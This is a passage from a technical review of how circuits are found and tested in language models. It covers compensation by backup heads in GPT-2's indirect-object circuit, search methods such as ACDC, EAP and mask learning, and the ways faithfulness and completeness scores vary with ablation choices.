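To check the labels on IOI, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did very little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more than removing one. The labels are also consistent with the heads' functions. The inputs of an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function in the IOI circuit, while the inputs of an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions.

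Searching in both directions also made the results more repeatable. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of runs. For IOI circuits with 5,000 connections, the combined search lowered the average difference by about 127 connections for ACDC and 510 for Edge Pruning. A noising search keeps one arbitrary input of each OR gate, so different runs keep different inputs.

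The sorting rule depends on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some independent connections will appear only in the noising circuit and look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues found that this problem was acceptably small when the two circuits were the same size, and they assume equal sizes throughout.

Even when the two lists are the same length, the rule discards the sizes of the two effects, which are more informative than membership in the lists. If we applied it to Vaidyanathan and colleagues' head scores and kept the top 26 heads in each direction, the name mover L9H9 would be on both lists. We would therefore classify it as an independent contributor, although it matters much less when the rest of the model is clean. The induction head L5H5 would get the same label, although nearly all of its noising effect depends on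 other heads.

A search that relies on single-component scores still misses a component that scores zero in both directions, like x₁ in the stacked model. Finding it requires changing several components at once.

### Pinning witnesses and learning over sets

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues ablate components jointly while pinning some later components at their clean values, which moves the name movers ahead of the backups in the importance ranking for IOI. They call the pinned components *witnesses*, a term from the philosophy and mathematics of causation.

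Pinning works when a backup would otherwise change its output. In the earlier example y = x + f, where f = 1 − x, ablating x leaves y at 1. If we pin f at its clean value of 0, ablating x lowers y to 0. Pinning makes no difference in the OR model, because x₂ is already active and stays at 1 whether or not we pin it. The loss appears only if we ablate both x₁ and x₂.

Because researchers rarely know which components to group or pin, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average over many random choices. Each time, they randomly choose a set of heads to ablate and some later heads to pin as witnesses, then measure the loss. A head's score is the average loss for sets that contain it minus the average loss for sets of the same size that don't. They compare sets of the same size because ablating more heads usually raises the loss, whichever heads they are.

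Random sampling takes too many runs on a large model, since most sets contain few relevant heads. *JuntaLearner*, their faster method, learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head an inclusion score of zero and choose a fairly large set size.
2. Draw several sets of that size, adding random noise to the inclusion scores and taking the heads with the highest totals.
3. If witnesses are in use, pin a random selection of later heads outside each set. Ablate the set and measure the loss in logit difference.
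4. Use a gradient to raise the inclusion scores of heads that make the loss larger.
5. Reduce the set size as training proceeds, and finally rank the heads by the gradients recorded during the whole run.

Step 3 actually ablates heads, so the measured losses include joint effects. The gradient in step 4 is still an approximation, because a head is either in a set or not, and calculating a gradient requires replacing this binary choice with a smooth one.

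Training time depends on the number of training steps and the number of sets and prompts in each step, not on the number of heads. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head separately. On GPT-2 small and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training was two to eight times slower than noising every head.

The experiments support learning over sets more strongly than they support pinning. On all three models, starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better circuits than training on single heads throughout. Pinning every eligible witness made the circuits worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On the Qwen3 model, pinning made the circuits more specific to the task but less faithful, and removing them did less damage.

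One likely reason is that pinning every later head blocks useful indirect effects as well as repair. A duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit affects the answer only through later heads, so its measured effect is zero if all of those are pinned or ablated. Pinning only a few witnesses leaves some of these routes open, but some backups can still compensate.

With one fixed configuration per model, JuntaLearner did about as well overall as ranking heads by their ordinary signed noising effects. The reversal of the IOI group scores shows that pinning can correct a known case of compensation, but not that it will improve a ranking of all the heads in a model.

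### Learning a mask over all components

Another way to change many components together is to learn a *mask*, which gives each component a value between 0 and 1. At 1 the component computes its output normally, at 0 it outputs its corrupted activation, and in between it outputs a blend of the two. Gradient descent adjusts the mask so that the model keeps its clean behaviour with as few components as possible.

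Earlier mask methods add a penalty for each component they keep. The researcher has to tune the strength of this penalty, training can be unstable, and a different circuit size requires a new mask. *Matryoshka attribution* removes the penalty and trains one ranking for all sizes. It is named after Russian nesting dolls, because each circuit contains all the smaller ones. A training step works like this:

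1. Pick a budget *k* at random, from 1 to one less than the number of components.
2. Add the same constant to every component's score and pass the results through a sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Choose the constant so that the mask values sum to *k*.
3. Run the clean prompt, blending each component's output with its corrupted activation according to the mask.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the clean answer, and use the gradient to update the scores.

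For example, three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when the budget is 1. When the budget is 2, they get about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with the budget and the order stays the same, so one training run produces circuits of every size. Training a separate mask for each size took about 50 times as much computation and gave worse results on the benchmark that *Matryoshka attribution* uses.

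After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the method's expected scores equal integrated gradients minus a constant, with the gradients averaged along a path on which all the components change together. Further training can correct the ranking of components, because each step measures the model's output under a new combination of masks.

Changing components together assigns some importance to a dormant backup, at least early in training. In Gong and colleagues' example, y = q + (1 − q) × b, the gradient on b is 1 − q. If we treat q as the mask value of the name movers, the backup's gradient is 0.5 when q is 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as training pushes q towards 1. The objective then barely separates the backup from a useless component, because the name movers already preserve the answer.

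JuntaLearner's usual objective has the opposite bias because it rewards sets whose removal does the most damage. Removing the name movers and the backup together destroys the output, while removing the name movers and a useless component changes nothing, so the objective favors selecting the backup. In the AND model, however, removing x₁ alone destroys the output, so adding x₂ to the set gains nothing. Matryoshka attribution has to keep both, since the output survives only if both are active.

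## How wrong scores change the circuit that is selected

Most circuit studies score each component or connection separately and then select the circuit from the scores, instead of learning a mask. An underestimate often leaves the selection unchanged, in which case it has no effect on the finished circuit.

### From a score to a place in the circuit

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, divide circuit discovery into scoring and selection, and note that researchers have paid much less attention to selection. For a circuit made of edges, it usually goes like this:

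1. Average each edge's score over all the prompts.
2. Rank the edges by signed score, which puts harmful edges last, or by absolute score, which puts strongly harmful edges near the top.
3. Keep the top *k* edges, or every edge whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. Delete any component that the remaining edges don't connect to both the input and the output.

Errors in the scores affect the two rules in step 3 differently. If a method halves every score, the top *k* edges stay the same, but a threshold excludes every edge whose true score is between one and two times the threshold. With a fixed *k*, only uneven errors can change which edges are selected. If one edge's score shrinks more than the others', a less important edge can replace it.

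Step 4 can turn one error into many. A component with no incoming edges in the circuit receives only corrupted input, so keeping it has the same effect as leaving it out. Hanna and colleagues therefore delete it along with its outgoing edges, which may leave the next component with no incoming edges either. On subject-verb agreement, where edge attribution patching (EAP) underrated the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, these deletions removed every edge from the circuits with 100 or 200 edges. When they selected 1,000 edges, 807 remained after the deletions with EAP, compared with 916 with EAP-IG.

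Hanna and colleagues select edges with a greedy search that starts from the logits. At each step, they add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. Every component therefore has a path to the output, but may not have one from the input. Underestimating one edge can also keep other edges out of the circuit. Suppose component A affects the output only through component B. If the edge from B to the logits scores too low to be added, the edge from A to B never becomes eligible, however high its score.

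A better search can't make up for bad scores. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which looks for the connected set of at most *k* edges with the highest total score. The totals were much higher, but the circuits were only slightly more faithful to the model. They suspect that the scores don't match the edges' true importance. Adding up individual edge scores also leaves out interactions, so maximising the total gives no reason to keep either input of the OR model.

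### Why many underestimates do no harm

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery than it might seem. Circuit discovery only requires knowing whether a component belongs in the circuit, not the exact size of its effect. A few components are also far more important than the rest, so they usually stay above the cutoff even if their scores fall by a large fraction.

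IOI scores support this for the top-ranked heads. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data for GPT-2 small, the head with the largest noising effect, L8H6, scores 1.214 and the 26th head scores 0.059, so L8H6 would still be in the top 26 if its score fell by 95%.

The argument is weaker further down the same ranking, where scores are closer together. The 7th head scores 0.451 and the 22nd scores 0.106, so a fourfold underestimate could lower a head by about 15 places. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that, on IOI, attribution patching underestimated the effect of the previous-token head L4H11 by a factor of 4.4. This moved the head from 7th place to 27th and out of a circuit of 20 heads. A second-order correction, which also accounts for the curvature of the output, raised it to 12th.

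Rushing and Nanda acknowledge two exceptions to their argument. On some narrow tasks, or with some ablation methods, the rest of the model may fully compensate for the ablation or overcompensate. If the model compensates much more for some components than for others, components near the cutoff may be wrongly included in the circuit or left out.

### Twenty-six places for 144 heads

Both exceptions occur in IOI. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their signed noising and denoising effects, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. They kept the top 26 because the hand-built circuit has 26 heads. The table shows some of the heads in that circuit.

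| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Rank | Noising effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 | 4 | 0.113 | 20 |
| L10H6 | Backup | 0.309 | 5 | 0.177 | 15 |
| L10H1 | Backup | 0.257 | 6 | 0.110 | 21 |
| L9H0 | Backup | 0.076 | 12 | −0.024 | 128 |
| L10H2 | Backup | 0.126 | 11 | 0.052 | 29 |
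| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 |

The four backups that behave like name movers (L10H10, L10H6, L10H1 and L9H0) rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that noising systematically ranks backup mechanisms too low. But only one of the four, L9H0, falls below the cut, and L9H9 stays above it despite losing almost nine-tenths of its effect, so the defence mostly holds for these heads.

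The name mover L9H6 drops from 2nd to 142nd. Noising this head raises the logit difference instead of lowering it, so a signed ranking classes one of the model's main name movers as harmful. L9H0 shows the same reversal on a much smaller scale. L10H2's effect stays positive but falls by more than half, which leaves the head three places below the cut.

The size of the circuit therefore strongly affects which heads are selected. A 14-head circuit chosen by noising would exclude all the backups except L9H7, and an 11-head circuit would also exclude L9H9. A researcher studying a new task has no hand-built circuit to use as a guide to the right size.

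Denoising misses more of the circuit than noising does. The top 26 heads by noising include 19 of the 26 heads in the hand-built circuit, while the top 26 by denoising include 14. All nine of the circuit's duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 is by denoising. The S-inhibition head L8H6 ranks first by noising and 133rd by denoising.

Both signed rankings also put the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, last. Ranking the noising effects by absolute value would put L10H7 first and L11H10 sixth. It would also bring back L9H6 in ninth place, though as a head that appears to harm the task. With the circuit size fixed at 26, these heads would displace others, including the previous-token head L2H2, which barely qualifies by signed score. Hanna and colleagues select by absolute score because they consider heads that hurt performance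 part of the model's behaviour, although a signed ranking would give a circuit that does the task better.

Each choice of score therefore tends to miss a particular kind of mechanism:

| Score | What it tends to leave out | Examples in IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | Components whose loss others can make up for | L9H6, L9H0 |
| Denoising | Components whose output is useful only together with other clean signals | L8H6, duplicate-token and previous-token heads |
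| Gradient on the clean prompt | Components that noising misses, plus those whose effect the gradient underestimates | L4H11 |
| Any signed score | Components that oppose the right answer | L10H7, L11H10 |

### How automatic searches recover hand-built circuits

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the kind of search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with all the model's edges and works backwards from the logits:

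1. Take one edge that leads into the current component and temporarily give it its corrupted activation.
2. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.
3. If the increase is below a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component back.

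Low scores affect ACDC differently from a ranking. In the OR model, ranking inputs by their noising scores would drop both, while ACDC keeps whichever one it tests second, so its circuit still works.

Testing edges also avoids some self-repair. Deleting the edge from L9H9 to the logits doesn't change what later heads receive from L9H9, so the backup heads don't respond. The test therefore measures roughly the head's direct effect, which is large. A backup head has a small direct effect while the name movers are active, so ACDC should still tend to delete its edge to the logits. Conmy and colleagues test edges from later layers first, so they test backups in layers 10 and 11 before the name movers in layer 9.

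On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But ACDC's results depend on its settings. On two tiny transformers built to run a known program, it did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On IOI, it did worse with the logit difference than with the KL divergence. One reason may be that deleting the negative name movers raises the logit difference, which doesn't count as a loss, whereas the KL divergence increases when the output changes in either direction.

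Syed and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP on IOI, greater-than and a task of completing argument names in Python documentation. They varied the circuit size and counted how many hand-found edges each method recovered and how many other edges it included. EAP did better on two of the tasks and ACDC on the third. On IOI, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had an EAP score beyond ±0.25, so a large score was a good sign that an edge belonged to the circuit.

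EAP succeeded even though its scores could be inaccurate. On the Python task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects on average. Doubling every score wouldn't change the ranking, which helps explain how EAP can still do well. Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it kept, but ACDC can't bring back edges that EAP dropped.

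A circuit can contain most of a known circuit and still leave out something essential. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-built IOI circuit reproduced none of the model's performance on the task.

### Circuits that change with the sample

The errors described so far are biases, which remain however many prompts a researcher uses. Circuits also change because researchers use a limited sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact patching effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. For EAP estimates, it often exceeded the mean, so EAP added noise of its own.

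They then used bootstrapping, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 across all models and tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The index was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799). Bootstrapping leaves out about a third of the original prompts each time, which may account for some of the difference.

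Changing the settings could alter the circuit even more. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one EAP-IG circuit had 28 edges, while another had 10 after a different replacement activation was used and the median score replaced the sum. Based on the reported overlap index, the two circuits shared only three edges, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts.

The results for IOI in the same model are harder to interpret because those circuits, which had between 3 and 12 edges, disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Differences between circuits that work this badly are weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

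Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This test would detect sampling noise but not bias. If a backup component scores near zero on every sample, every circuit will leave it out, and the index can still be 1.

Noise can also change the sign of an edge's score. Across ten samples of IOI prompts, Nikankin and colleagues found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small with non-negligible average scores had positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others. They then kept only edges whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely on one side of a cut-off. On their validation data, this filter improved circuits selected for good task performance in all six combinations of model and task. When the goal was to match the full model, the filter made circuits worse in four of the six.

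Their interval is also too narrow to show how much a score would change with new prompts. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates that variation, but they divide it by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples. With ten samples, dividing makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be, so unstable edges can pass the filter.

### Circuits that change with the kind of prompt

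A model may also process different prompts in different ways, and then no single circuit describes them all. But two searches can return different circuits even when the model processes the prompts in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a copying task, in which a model is given a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must supply the next word. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training text, added a mixed control condition, and ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

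Circuits from different bands had different edges, and those for rare words were larger. But edges found in only one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band returned different circuits that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When each of several edges is sufficient without the others, a small difference in the prompts determines which one ACDC deletes.

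To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, they first confirmed by direct ablation that the model used different components for each rule. Their original tests then found that the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made larger changes to the prompts, such as adding a third person to IOI or switching from active to passive sentences. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant and tested it on another variant of the same task. A circuit failed to transfer if it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the sampling error in the test. Among 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs,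 in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits didn't transfer in both directions for any of the seven pairs.

The clearest example uses prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth. This is good evidence that the model doesn't treat all positions alike. Some of the smaller failures may instead be due to which prompts were used to find the circuit, because the allowance for sampling error covered only the choice of test prompts.

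The two studies are compatible, since changing word frequency leaves the structure of the prompt unchanged, while Rai and colleagues' variants often change it. Both show that overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they work the same way. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one.

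Mixing different kinds of prompts can also lower scores. If an edge has an effect of 0.4 on half the prompts and none on the rest, its average effect is 0.2, and it may fall below the selection threshold even though nothing else in the model compensates for it. Keeping enough edges can avoid this. Rai and colleagues searched an equal mixture of addition problems and box questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of edges. The resulting circuit performed about as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 2% in neither.

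### Telling a missed backup from sampling noise

These causes leave different traces when a researcher adds prompts, repeats the search or ablates other components:

| Cause of a missing component | Effect of adding prompts | Repeated searches | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise near the cut | The score settles on one side | The component appears in some circuits but not others | Use a larger sample |
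| A backup that scores low in a ranking | The score stays low | The component is missing every time | Ablate the main components and score it again |
| Two components that can replace each other, in a search like ACDC | Both single scores stay low | Usually one of the two appears, but not both | Ablate both together |
| Different mechanisms for different prompts | The average settles, but scores on single prompts fall into groups | The result depends on the mix of prompts | Search each group separately and test the circuits on the others |

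Vaidyanathan and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals, so these checks can be applied to IOI. L9H6 has a noising effect of −0.473 ± 0.029, far below the selection threshold of 0.059. With only 50 pairs of prompts instead of 1,000, the interval would widen to about ±0.13 and still not reach the threshold. Sampling noise therefore can't explain why this head is missing. Its denoising effect is 1.085, which suggests instead that the rest of the model compensates for it.

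L10H2 is harder to classify. Its noising effect is 0.052 ± 0.024, so another sample could easily rank it above L2H2, the head in 26th place. But its effect rises sixfold after the name movers are removed, and sampling noise can't explain that increase, because the interval on it is only ±0.015. L10H2 is therefore a real backup that also lies near the cutoff, and a larger sample alone would not have revealed its role.

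## Testing whether the finished circuit is faithful and complete

Once researchers have selected a circuit, they test it by ablating many components together. This reveals some errors that don't show up in the scores of single components. But the tests are still ablations, so the interactions that distort component scores can distort the test results too.

### Three requirements for a circuit

Wang and colleagues require a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the components in the set C compute their outputs normally and all others are ablated. M is the full model, ∅ is the empty set, and C \ K is C without the components in K.

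A circuit is *faithful* if it does about as well as the model, so that this gap is small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

For the IOI circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, which leaves the 87% usually quoted for this circuit. Many later studies use a normalised score instead:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than a model with every component ablated.

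A circuit is *complete* if it also responds to damage as the model does. For every set K of components in the circuit, this *incompleteness score* should be small:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

A circuit is *minimal* if each of its components matters in at least one situation. For every component v, there should be some set K of other circuit components that makes this difference large:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

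A small example is the OR model, y = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with an extra component x₃ that has no effect on y. Each activation is 1 normally and 0 when ablated.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Largest incompleteness score | Components that fail minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 1 | 1 | None |
| {x₁, x₂} | 1 | 0 | None |
| {x₁, x₂, x₃} | 1 | 0 | x₃ |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. The first is incomplete, because removing x₁ lowers y to 0 in the circuit, while y stays at 1 in the full model, which still has x₂. In the second circuit, removing x₁ alone changes nothing, but removing it after x₂ lowers y from 1 to 0, so x₁ passes the minimality test. In the third, removing x₃ never changes y, so x₃ fails the test.

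Completeness must hold for every subset of the circuit's components, so a researcher who tests too few subsets may wrongly call a circuit complete. Minimality requires only one suitable subset for each component, so a poor search may make a useful component look unnecessary.

### A faithful circuit can lack its backups

The faithfulness test leaves the circuit intact, so in IOI the name movers stay active and the backups have little to do. Omitting the backups therefore changes the result little. Wang and colleagues showed this with a naive circuit of 13 heads that contained no backups and no negative name movers. Its logit difference differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. The small gap may be partly due to omissions that offset each other, since leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference.

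Testing completeness exactly is impractical, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads gave low incompleteness scores for the 26-head circuit, but the naive circuit did much worse than the model after the same removals. The third method, a greedy search, built K one head at a time to make the score as large as possible. It found sets with scores of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, nearly 90% of the original logit difference, and similarly large scores for the naive circuit.

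Even the IOI circuit is therefore incomplete by the formal definition. The sets the greedy search found usually mixed heads from several groups and had no clear interpretation, so it's unclear from them which mechanism is missing. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls completeness the closest available proxy for whether a circuit runs the same algorithm as the model, but notes that it is intractable to compute.

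Gong and colleagues avoid the search by testing a single removal that they already know to be informative. Let S be the three name movers. Their score compares how much the model and the circuit each lose when S goes:

incompleteness = |[F(M) − F(M \ S)] − [F(C) − F(C \ S)]|

This formula compares two drops in performance, while Wang and colleagues' formula compares two performance levels. A circuit that always performs 0.5 below the model would therefore score 0 on this formula, although it isn't fully faithful.

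Gong and colleagues started from a primary circuit without the backups and added eight heads at a time:

| Circuit | Incompleteness | Documented backups among the added heads |
|---|---|---|
| Primary circuit | 0.47 | – |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 | 0.25 on average |
| With the top eight by GradDrop | 0.31 | 0 |
| Documented circuit, with all the backups | 0.30 | 8 |
| With the top eight by CoAx | 0.24 | 4 |
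| With the eight heads that have the largest effects once the name movers are gone | 0.18 | 1 |

Adding the heads that CoAx recovers to the primary circuit halves its incompleteness. Adding the documented backup heads instead leaves the circuit more incomplete, which fits the earlier finding that about half of the change among attention heads comes from heads other than these backups.

However, a low score doesn't show that the added heads are backups. GradDrop's selection contains none of the eight documented backup heads, yet it does about as well as adding all eight. The best selection contains only one of them.

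Gong and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they removed the name movers together with each selection of heads and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. On average across prompts, the logit difference was off by 0.99 with CoAx's heads, 1.71 with the selection that scored 0.18, and 2.70 with GradDrop's. With random heads, it was off by 1.24, so by this measure CoAx is only modestly better than chance. The gap between CoAx and random heads is clearer in the output probabilities, where the KL divergence from the documented removal was 0.17 for CoAx and 0.47 for random heads.

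### Ablating everything can do less damage than ablating the circuit

The faithfulness gap, F(M) − F(C), is the joint noising effect of all the components outside the circuit. It therefore contains every interaction among them, and a small gap can hide large effects that cancel. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it for the IOI circuit on 1,000 pairs of prompts, replacing each ablated head's activation with the one from the paired ABC prompt:

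| Heads ablated | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs.

If the two groups acted independently, ablating both would cost 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual loss is smaller, so the cross-interaction is negative:

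3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.51

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report −2.52, which they calculated before rounding.

The negative number means that the other 118 heads have different effects depending on whether the circuit is active. While it is active, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Once the circuit is removed, ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. The 2.52 is the difference between these two effects.

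One likely reason is that when only the circuit takes its ABC activations, the remaining heads still process a sentence about Mary and John but receive signals that belong to a sentence about three other people. Ablating all the heads removes this conflict.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, saw the same reversal when they removed edges. For IOI and greater-than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit when they used counterfactual replacements, but not when they used zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit's quality.

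### Six choices that change the faithfulness score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders list the decisions behind an ablation test in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. A researcher has to choose:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths from input to output;
- what to put in place of the removed activations;
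- whether to treat each token position separately;
- whether to insert corrupted activations into a clean run or clean ones into a corrupted run;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then varied the test of the IOI circuit:

| Test | Score of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Original: mean ablation of heads, at the positions named in the circuit | 87% |
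| Edges instead of heads | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% at the named positions |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower (for edges, the difference was not statistically significant) |
| Token positions ignored | Lower |
| Only prompts that mention the subject first ("John and Mary") | Higher than for prompts that mention the answer first |

A score above 100% means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so the edge test at those positions best represents their hypothesis.

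Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements show the combined effect of these choices. With all heads ablated as the baseline, the IOI circuit's normalised faithfulness is (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68, or 61%. They used activations from single ABC prompts instead of averages and ignored token positions. Miller and colleagues found that both changes lower the score.

The direction of an effect can differ between circuits. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit for completing argument names in Python documentation (the *docstring* circuit). It scored poorly when they kept its heads only at the token positions listed in its description. They infer that the heads also contribute significantly at positions the description leaves out.

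#### The order of averaging

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit when they averaged the percentages.

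The average score can also be near 100% because large errors on different prompts cancel out. On a few IOI prompts, the circuit's score reached tens of thousands of percent, and scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Wu and Barez ran into this problem in *Query Circuits* (2026) when they looked for a separate circuit for each exam question. On one question, the full model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scored 0.10. The circuit's normalised faithfulness was 0.26 / 0.12, or about 2.2, because the model's scores on the two prompts were so close. On another question, normalised faithfulness was −1.57.

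Wu and Barez replace the score with one that stays between 0 and 1:

1 − min(1, |F(M) − F(C)| / |F(M) − F(∅)|)

Here F is computed on a single question, and F(∅) is the full model's score on the corrupted prompt. Under the new score, doing too well and doing too badly are equal errors. But every circuit beyond a certain distance scores 0, so the score can't show which of two such circuits is worse.

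#### The replacement helps to define the task

Miller and colleagues give an example from a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the model scores about that when they mean-ablate all of it. With resample ablation, the accuracy is 0%, because the replacement activations always come from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also gets 0%. This is an example of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

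The choice of ablation also explains why ACDC did badly with corrupted activations on the tiny transformers built to run known programs. In one of these models, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information, but replacing it with a corrupted activation (resample ablation) preserves it, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. The list of correct edges assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a list that matched resample ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

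They recommend testing a circuit at the level of detail at which it is defined. If the circuit consists of edges, the test should ablate edges, and if it specifies token positions, the test should treat positions separately. They see no single correct replacement value. Zero ablation suits a study of how the model produces a name at all, while mean ablation suits a study of how it produces one name rather than the other.

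#### What later studies do

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring the first recommendation. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B. A *source-level* test keeps every edge that leaves A, including those to heads outside the circuit, while an *edge-level* test keeps only the edge to B. On their copying task, source-level tests raised a circuit's measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

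Later studies have moved towards normalised scores but still use different replacements. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses mean ablation, while Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues use activations from paired prompts. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

Within a single study, too, the more faithful of two circuits can be the worse one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size found by automatic searches. In one setting with zero ablation, among the pairs that faithfulness ranked in the wrong order, the more faithful circuit performed worse than the other by an average of 11.75 percentage points on new prompts.

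### Statistical tests and random circuits

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what a bad circuit would score. Shi and colleagues turned the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the prompts and lower on the other half. Shi and colleagues allow anything between 40% and 60%.
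- **Independence.** After the removal of the circuit, the model's score on a prompt should carry no information about its original score on that prompt.
- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they add a random path to the circuit and then delete one of its edges.

They applied the tests to six circuits:

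| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
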